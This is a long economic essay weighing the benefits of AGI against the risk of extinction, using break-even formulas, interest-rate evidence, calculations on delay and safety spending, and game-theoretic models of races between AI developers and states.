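In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the 12% they gave for a disaster that killed more than a tenth of humanity. If the same ratio held for the rapid scenario, the risk of extinction would be about 2.5%. In Jones's second model, without longer lives, that risk is acceptable in exchange for fast growth when gamma is 2 (the limit is 4.9%) but not when gamma is 3 (the limit is 1.9%). The 2.5% figure also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

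The danger does not rise exactly in step with the economic gain. AI that only assisted people could still help someone make a biological weapon, which is one reason the experts' figure for slow progress is above zero. The danger also depends on how developers build AI. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

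### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be more informative than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less money available to lend, borrowers have to pay more for it. The simplest version of the theory is

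r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is the same gamma as in Jones's models. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and it includes the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% a year means a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% means 31%.

There is some evidence for both parts of the theory. Chow and colleagues find that real rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth. For the effect of mortality, they have to rely on evidence about individual behaviour. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

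In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues calculated that a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the 30-year real interest rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction, but changing this from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to the rate. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong.

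Rates have risen a good deal since then. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 3.19% on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that an August auction produced the highest 30-year real yield in nearly 25 years. In March, when the rate was 2.75%, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that it was still within historical norms and far below what 30% growth would imply, and both points also hold at 3.19%.

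Most of the rise probably has other causes. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) points to government debt and heavy borrowing by large companies, some of it to pay for AI. Companies can push rates up by borrowing for data centres even if nobody expects explosive growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up changes in the estimated long-run real rate in the days around AI news. The changes summed to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so this news does not explain the rise.

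*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 major model releases. Bond yields fell, mainly after releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress towards AGI. On the simple theory, investors came to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which would be a strange reaction to such progress. But yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth, if the gains go mostly to wealthy households whose saving raises demand for safe bonds.

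The theory has other exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", and Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable to people who are already rich. Rates could also rise before AGI arrives because people compete to be wealthy when it does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this competition, in which wealth determines how much machine labour each person will control.

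The most important limitation for premise 3 is that a moderate risk of extinction would barely affect interest rates. A 10% risk spread over 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of wars, deficits and central banks. Hubinger's 10% risk within a decade would add about one point to the ten-year rate. A 99% risk within ten years would add 46 points, so current rates are strong evidence only that investors don't think extinction is nearly certain. But even an investor who expected extinction would have little reason to bet on it, because the bet pays only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings.

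## Waiting, narrower AI and spending on safety

Break-even calculations usually compare building AGI now with never building it. Developers could also wait until they know how to make it safer, build less capable AI that brings some of the same benefits, or put more money into safety research. The value at stake in building AGI now is the gain over the best of these alternatives, which may be far less than $14 quadrillion. If a slower plan would bring $12 quadrillion at almost no risk, rushing would add only $2 quadrillion. At $10 million per life, that would justify a risk of about 2%, instead of 15%.

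### What a ten-year delay costs

At a discount rate of 5%, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of AGI from $14 quadrillion to about $8.6 quadrillion ($14 quadrillion / 1.05¹⁰), a loss of 39%. The first year of delay alone costs about $670 trillion, more than five times the world's annual output.

To repay that loss, the delay has to make AGI safer. If 8.2 billion lives are worth $82 quadrillion, launching now with a risk p of extinction has an expected value, in quadrillions of dollars, of

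(1 − p) × 14 − p × 82 = 14 − 96p

A perfectly safe launch in ten years is worth $8.6 quadrillion, the same as launching now with a 5.6% risk of catastrophe. If the risk today is lower than that, waiting ten years loses more value than it saves, even if it removes the risk completely. If the risk today is 10%, launching now is worth $4.4 quadrillion, and waiting ten years is better if it brings the risk down to about 7%. The 7% figure discounts deaths ten years from now in the same way as money. Without discounting them, the risk has to fall to 4.6%.

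These thresholds depend on the same uncertain numbers as the break-even risk. If a life is valued at $100 million, a delay that made AGI perfectly safe would be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe were only 0.65%. In Russell's scenario where output takes twenty years to rise tenfold, AGI is worth $6.8 quadrillion and the 5.6% threshold falls to about 3%. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die during the wait. Because of these deaths, Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing only briefly before deploying it.

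### Binder's rule for when to launch

Another drawback of waiting is that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe AGI might have prevented, could destroy humanity in the meantime. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* mentions Damon Binder's 2021 model of this trade-off as an alternative to Jones's approach. Binder's model has a simple solution.

Let q be the risk that a launch destroys humanity, and let safety work reduce it at a rate r a year. Let h be the yearly chance of extinction from everything else, which a successful launch would end. The chance of a good outcome from launching at time t is

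P = e^(−ht) × (1 − q), where q = q₀e^(−rt)

Another year of waiting reduces the launch risk by about rq. It also adds a chance h of extinction from another cause, but this is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − q. People should therefore wait as long as rq is greater than h(1 − q), and launch when

q = h / (h + r)

If r is 10% and h is 0.1%, the answer is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. A risk that starts at 10% takes 23 years to fall to that level, and waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to almost 97%.

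Bostrom's rule has nearly the same form as Binder's, but it uses the yearly death rate of individuals, 2.5%, instead of the yearly chance of extinction. That is why Bostrom would launch at a risk of 19% and Binder at 1%. In Binder's model, only the survival of humanity matters, so deaths from old age before the launch don't count as a loss.

The 1% threshold depends heavily on h, the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. The superforecasters' estimates imply that h is about 1 in 13,000. With that figure, people should wait until the launch risk falls below 0.08%, which takes almost 50 years if it starts at 10%. With h at 1%, they should launch once the risk falls to 9%. A government that feared its own destruction in a nuclear war might use a figure that high and launch at a risk much too large for everyone else. A new safety technique could do harm if it lowered the risk just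 enough to persuade such a government to launch.

### Whether waiting makes AGI safer

Binder's rule assumes that the risk falls by the same percentage every year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens if nobody knows how productive safety research is. His scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development proceeds at full speed, AI surpasses the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

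A regulator wants to limit the risk to about 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a rival could catch up in that time. Without new safety research, the danger by the end of the period would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a lab put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months on the scenario's central assumption, and the whole task would take 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both limits.

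One plan that can meet them is for the lab to do only safety research at first, then follow the development path it would otherwise have taken. The lab's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It can use much of the rest for safety. In the version Gan highlights, the risk of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

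Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would be well worth that price. But the figures come from one group's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The remaining 8% is also higher than the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for fast growth when gamma is 2.

Houlden reaches more mixed conclusions by adding pauses to Jones's model. In *The AI Dilemma*, AI brings growth of 30% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which a six-month pause reduces to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. Otherwise, it does slight harm because it delays growth.

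Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, assuming that the yearly risk keeps falling for as long as the pause lasts. The results include pauses of five and 13 years, which lower the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively, but often it was best not to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in these calculations. The code had settled on the best of a group of similar options instead of searching every option. With the corrected code, pausing was best in more cases. The published table still has the old results, so it is poor evidence against pausing.

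Waiting can be worthwhile even if AGI becomes no safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Suppose a new AGI is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 20% risk of extinction. The average risk is 10%, so launching now is worth $4.4 quadrillion, as before. If a year of tests would reveal which is true, developers could wait and launch the system only if it is safe. That plan is worth ½ × $14 quadrillion / 1.05, or $6.7 quadrillion.

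This reasoning depends on the harm being permanent. If people could undo it, developers could launch at once and switch the system off when problems appeared. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when the harm is irreversible, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. They also found that gradual adoption can be best, because it gives society time to learn about the risks.

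### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. The world already contains nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, so standing still is dangerous too. If the yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, depends on the level of technology, A, the total danger is

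X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stage halves the time people spend in it. A stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% carries a total risk of almost 10% if it lasts a century and about 5% if it lasts 50 years. A society that stopped there permanently would eventually be destroyed.

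Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. When gamma is above 1, this effect is strong enough in the model that the yearly risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

In their main example, however, speed helps only a little. If the risk today is about 0.1% a year and gamma is 1.5, humanity has roughly a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology at once raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An AGI that made such a jump possible would therefore reduce the chance of survival if launching it carried a risk of more than about 1.1%.

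Their result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology accelerates but protective measures do not, and catastrophe becomes certain. They also consider risks that come from developing a technology rather than from using it. If every new invention carries a one-off risk, inventing things sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. The launch of an AGI looks more like a one-off risk, although a system that people keep running could remain dangerous for years.

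In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress altogether, but a much weaker one against delaying AGI for a few years while work continues on vaccines, disease monitoring and AI safety.

### AI that assists people instead of replacing them

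Another alternative is to build AI that helps people work but never replaces them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates the cost of this choice by comparing a "Tool World", where AI only assists, with an "Agent World", where AI systems can do whole jobs and firms can create more of them by buying computing power.

Output in the two worlds is

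Tool World: Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α [A (L + ωM)]^(1−α)

where K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of AI workers. Each AI worker does the work of ω people, and Sytsma tries values from 1 to 10. The exponent α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of income. In both worlds, research improves A. AI tools make human researchers between 10% and 90% more productive in Tool World, while in Agent World the AI systems are researchers themselves.

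Many of these numbers are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them.

| World | Average growth a year, 2025–2045 | Median growth a year | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, the average economy in Agent World is about 3.6 times as large as the one in Tool World. The difference depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. In about 2% of the runs, where the AI workers are few and inefficient, Tool World grows slightly faster.

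Sytsma calculates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. That is about $103,000 to $241,000 for the average American. Someone who values their life at $10 million should accept an extra 1% to 2.4% risk of death for that sum.

The actual difference in risk could fall inside that range. If a quarter of the disasters in the 2026 expert forecasts ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be about two percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The comparison is rough, since slow progress differs from deliberately restricting AI to tools, but it suggests that the choice is much closer than $14 quadrillion would imply.

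Some of Sytsma's assumptions favour Agent World. In the model, developers have already solved the safety problems, the economy adjusts smoothly, and tools raise output only by speeding up research. Software that let an accountant serve twice as many clients would therefore add nothing directly, which helps explain why Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than a world without AI. On the other hand, the calculation stops in 2045, when the gap between Agent World and Tool World is still widening in many runs, and it leaves out the value of longer lives.

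The report also estimates, with great uncertainty, that having Agent World a year earlier is worth about 60% of annual GDP. If each life is valued at $10 million, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point. Russell's much larger prize gives a similar figure, at most 0.7 percentage points, because it is spread over the whole world's population.

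The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that people would lose little by doing without AGI. He would prevent developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, but allow many systems with one or two of these qualities. A program that plays the board game Go better than any human is very capable but narrow. A system that answers questions on every subject but takes no action is general but passive. Developers could also combine several limited systems in ways that people can monitor.

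*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that narrower AI tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". Biologists and chemists could use them to develop new medicines, without an artificial scientist to replace them. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". For systems with some autonomy, he wants developers to state the probability of failure and give good reasons to believe it, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. He hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually guarantee, for example, that people can always switch a system off.

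Aguirre does not estimate how much economic benefit "almost everything" covers. In Sytsma's model tools provide very little of that benefit, but Sytsma assumed tight limits on what tools could do, so the result does not refute Aguirre. Customers may also want more autonomy than tools offer. Sytsma cites the independent writer Gwern, who argues that AI agents naturally outperform tools at many tasks. Tools can also be dangerous, and Aguirre lists chemical weapons, large-scale fraud and manipulation among the possible misuses. He thinks society could probably manage these dangers, though not easily.

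He also argues that waiting, unlike rushing, keeps the choice open. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools cannot, people can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That is fair for a short delay, but over ten years, at the current rate, about 620 million people would die, or one in 13 of those alive today, and some of them might have lived much longer with AGI.

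### How much to spend on safety

Spending on safety research could reduce the risk without delaying the benefits. Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. This shows that people will make large economic sacrifices to avoid a fairly small risk of death, though he does not claim that the amount was right. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year.

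Jones then asks what share of income, s, people should spend on making AI safer, if they care only about their own lives. His rule is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

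In the full model, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. He then runs the model 10 million times with risks between 0% and 2% and different values for the other assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

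In the remaining third, it was zero. Spending nothing is best in Jones's model when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what removing that risk is worth, in years of income. In the main case, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall below 1 if the risk were ten times smaller or the research five times less effective.

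These results fail a simple check because the model counts the benefits of ten years of spending but subtracts the cost of only one year. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000, and removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

Including all ten years of cost removes T from the condition for spending nothing. The left-hand side becomes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the best level of spending in the main case is zero. It rises above zero once the risk passes about 2.4%, and reaches about 8% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The same correction divides the simpler rule's 1.8% by ten, and the 8.1% average is too high for the same reason. Large safety budgets are therefore easy to justify if the risk is 5% to 10%, as the researchers' median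 estimates suggest, but not if it is 1% and safety research is as expensive as Jones assumes.

Spending is so low that the case for raising it does not depend on his model. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risks of every kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the total effort, because it leaves out the cost of safety regulations and work that also serves other purposes. The figure is also six years old. Even so, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion, over 3,000 times Ord's estimate. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested that a tax on AI chips could pay for the research.

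Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile, counting American lives alone, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. On Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, it would do so if the risk without the spending were 5%, but not if it were 1%. Spending $10 billion a year is much easier to defend, because over ten years it would only need to cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000.

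## What the first developer would gain, and why it might race

The break-even formulas treat humanity as one decision-maker that receives the whole gain and bears the whole loss. The first company or state to build AGI would get only a share of each. Its choice depends on how large those shares are and on what it expects its rivals to do.

### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, found that US businesses outside farming captured only a tiny fraction of the benefit to society from technological advances. An earlier version of the study put the share at about 2.2%. Innovators began with about 7% of the benefit, and competition then eroded their extra profit by about 20% a year. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

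The "alchemist fallacy" in the title is the belief that someone who learned to turn lead into gold would become immensely rich. Once others copied the method, gold would be nearly as cheap as lead. Investors make the same mistake when they value machine labour at today's wages and expect its inventor to collect the total.

Even so, 2.2% of Russell's $14 quadrillion is about $310 trillion, more than two and a half times the world's annual output. If growth is slower and AGI is worth $3 quadrillion, the share is still $66 trillion. Nordhaus's figure is an average for all innovators over half a century, so we can't use it to determine what one company would earn from one unusual invention. But it suggests that the first developer would probably gain far less than society as a whole, unless something prevents rivals from copying the invention.

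### How long a lead lasts

At a discount rate of 5%, an extra profit that lasts forever is worth about 20 times the yearly amount. If rivals halve the profit every year, it is worth about 1.35 times the initial yearly amount, and if they halve it every six months, it is worth about 0.7 times that amount. A permanent lead is therefore worth roughly 15 to 30 times as much as a lead that fades at those speeds.

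Leads in AI have faded about that quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of leads on benchmark tests at six to 12 months. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to its Mythos within six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). OpenAI started the current boom with ChatGPT in 2022 and has more than 900 million weekly users. But Anthropic has overtaken it since December 2025, mainly because of its coding assistant, Claude Code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

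A developer could keep profiting after losing its technical lead if customers find it hard to leave. PitchBook argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software and compliance systems that they would not easily replace it. Graylin sees no such loyalty and attributes much of Anthropic's growth to a rush to try AI agents. OpenAI lost first place, which is some evidence for his view, although it kept its large audience.

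Open models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down. Graylin argues that Chinese developers release theirs to make AI a cheap commodity, and that most of the economy needs a good-enough model more than the best one. In a study of 51 company AI projects that he took part in, the median productivity gain was 71% where agents worked alone and passed difficult cases to people, but 30% where people had to approve the work. At least at first, these gains went to the companies that used AI well rather than to the AI developers.

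He warns investors with the example of Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. In March 2000 it was the world's most valuable company, worth about $555 billion. Its shares then lost more than 85% of their value in two years and did not regain their peak until December 2025, although the internet grew as much as enthusiasts had predicted. Cisco still made large profits, so its history is better evidence that investors can overpay for a pioneer's shares than that pioneers earn nothing.

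AGI might break this pattern by improving itself. A developer that is six months ahead when its AGI starts to make research ten times faster can make five years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reaches the same point. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and rivals have similar tools. A rival would also speed up when it reached AGI, so the lead would become permanent only if the leader could keep improving faster or stop the rival.

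A state might try to stop the first developer by force. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If an AGI could disable a rival's weapons or computers, the winner would gain lasting power as well as profit, and Nordhaus's 2.2% would be a poor guide to what it gained.

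### Revenue, losses and commitments

So far, AI companies near the front have earned large revenues, but their costs have sometimes been larger. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge, mainly due to a rise in the company's value.

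Anthropic has also committed to spending $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. That is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Roughly half is due before December 2030, or about $105 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at about $70 billion and the company's cash and short-term investments at $132 billion.

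OpenAI has not published its accounts, so these figures come from press reports. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Files for IPO Just Days After Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $85 billion in 2028 and not to have positive cash flow until 2030.

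These commitments could make it harder for a company to hold back a new system, because a long pause would reduce its income while it still had to pay for the computing power it had promised to buy.

Investors still expect large profits. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But if investors were certain it would receive 2.2% of $14 quadrillion, it would be worth about 150 times as much. They must doubt that AGI will arrive soon, that it will be worth so much, or that Anthropic will keep that large a share.

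A developer could favour a gamble that is bad for humanity even if it would capture only a small share of the gain. Consider a company with Anthropic's market value of $2 trillion and its roughly 5,300 employees, and suppose that AGI would double its value. If the company counts only its current value and its employees' lives, at $10 million each, it could lose about $2.05 trillion in a catastrophe. Its break-even risk is 2 / (2 + 2.05), or 49%, compared with 15% for humanity at the same value of life. The people who run the company might still refuse such a risk, because they have families and may care about everyone else, but the company's financial interests alone would not give them a reason to refuse.

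### Two labs that expect each other to build

Competition can lead a developer to take a bad gamble even when it fully counts its own losses. Suppose two labs, North and South, can each build AGI or hold back. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. Whichever lab builds it, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each lab loses 500. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

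If North builds alone, its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20. If both build, North's expected prize falls by half, so its expected result is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 500, or −60. The table gives North's results, and South's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | South holds back | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 0 | −100 |
| North builds | −20 | −60 |

North should build if it expects South to build, because −60 is better than −100. By holding back, North would give up its chance of the prize and still be exposed to the same catastrophe. South reasons the same way, so both build and both expect to lose, although both would be better off if neither did.

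If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it would cost each lab 5,000. If South builds, North's expected result would then be −1,000 for holding back and −960 for building, so building would still be better by 40, as before. But the result of building alone would fall from −20 to −920. A worse catastrophe therefore gives North a stronger reason to hold back only if it trusts South to do the same.

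### Tan's "suicide region"

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams can improve their chances of finishing first by taking fewer safety precautions. More teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about each team's progress can all increase the danger.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the moment when a developer could deploy AGI and fears that its rival is about to do so. The expected results of deploying first and of coming second are

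First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of AGI, S is the share that goes to the loser, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I is the cost of deploying. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. It disappears when a player compares them, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Deploying first is better whenever

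V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

and D has no influence on the answer. A player that could instead keep the world as it is, with no AGI from anyone, would deploy only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan's "suicide region" lies between these two values, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait for an even larger prize, [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

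The table uses a deployment cost of 10, a 20% risk and no share for the loser.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | A player with a rival deploys if V is above | A player without a rival | A planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 1,262.5 | 2,512.5 |

A prize of 100 is in the suicide region in both rows. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the prize needed to justify the risk rises, while the prize needed to trigger the race stays at 12.5.

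Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. With AGI, a player that holds back can still die in a catastrophe its rival causes.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If North thinks its own AGI would carry a 20% risk and South's a 30% risk, beating South reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If North would lose 500 in a catastrophe, that reduction adds 50 to the value of being first; if it would lose 5,000, the reduction adds 500. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and observes that the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all used a version of this argument. A developer may make the argument sincerely and may even be right. But if two developers each believe they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken, and both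 have an extra reason to hurry.

### What Tan's result requires

Tan assumes that the loser's share of the prize, S, is close to zero, arguing that the first AGI would dominate economically and militarily. The commercial evidence points the other way for now, since several companies earn billions from similar models and the leader has changed. If the loser received half the prize, there would be no gain from being first. A modest share would not prevent the race, however, because with S at 30%, the value that triggers it rises only from 12.5 to about 31, still far below 100.

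The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whether a player races or holds back. In the example with North and South, the risk is 20% either way. If competition made both labs careless and raised the risk to 30%, North's result when both build would be 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 500, or −115, which is worse than the −100 it gets by leaving South to build alone. When racing adds to the risk, a larger catastrophe does deter. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 5,000, North should hold back as soon as racing raised the risk above about 21%.

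This matters because Tan's formula for safety, π = 1 − e^(−λτ), rises with the research time τ, where λ is how quickly research makes AGI safer. If North held back and South used the extra time for safety research, the danger would fall. Tan rules this out at the moment of decision by comparing deploying first with letting a rival deploy just as soon and just as safely. That comparison may fit the last few days of a very close race, but it is less convincing for a race with years to run.

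### The RAND model, where restraint can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a careful pace or accelerate. The model assumes that one of them is certain to get AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x of getting AGI first, where x is less than one half.

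Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. The table gives one country's expected result for two values of c.

| Cost of the danger | This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | Careful | 60 | 6 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 54 | 30 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50, although they would each have got 60 by being careful. When c is 30, a country with a careful rival does better to be careful too. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

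(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left-hand side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating against a careful rival. Here it is 0.3 × 80, or 24.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 whether c is 10 or 30, because the country loses c to the danger either way, as in Tan's model. In both models, then, the best response to a rival that is already racing is to accelerate. The models differ in whether restraint by the rival is a real possibility. Tan treats the race as underway and the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose at the start.

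*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result for two sides choosing whether to build superintelligence. If both think the risk of catastrophe is above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of catastrophe, neither wants to build it if the other doesn't. This is the break-even formula applied to one competitor instead of all humanity. When a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the paper finds that a 10% risk is enough to make an agreement not to build stable, as long as each side can be confident that the other will keep it.

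But the threshold depends on what the people in charge want. One reader of the post pointed out that AGI might save an individual leader from dying of old age. Someone who cares mostly about living longer could accept a much higher risk, as Bostrom's calculations show.

Cooperation may also be possible when the prize is military dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. It concludes that, under these assumptions, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy. It argues that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to cooperate if it could rely on the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United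 States and China sabotage each other in a simple version of its game-theoretic model, but that cooperation may become possible when the model includes accumulating risks to human survival.

### Trust as AGI gets closer

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that invest year after year without knowing when AGI will arrive. If p is the chance that it does not arrive this year, and each country sticks to one strategy, restraint is stable when

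[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

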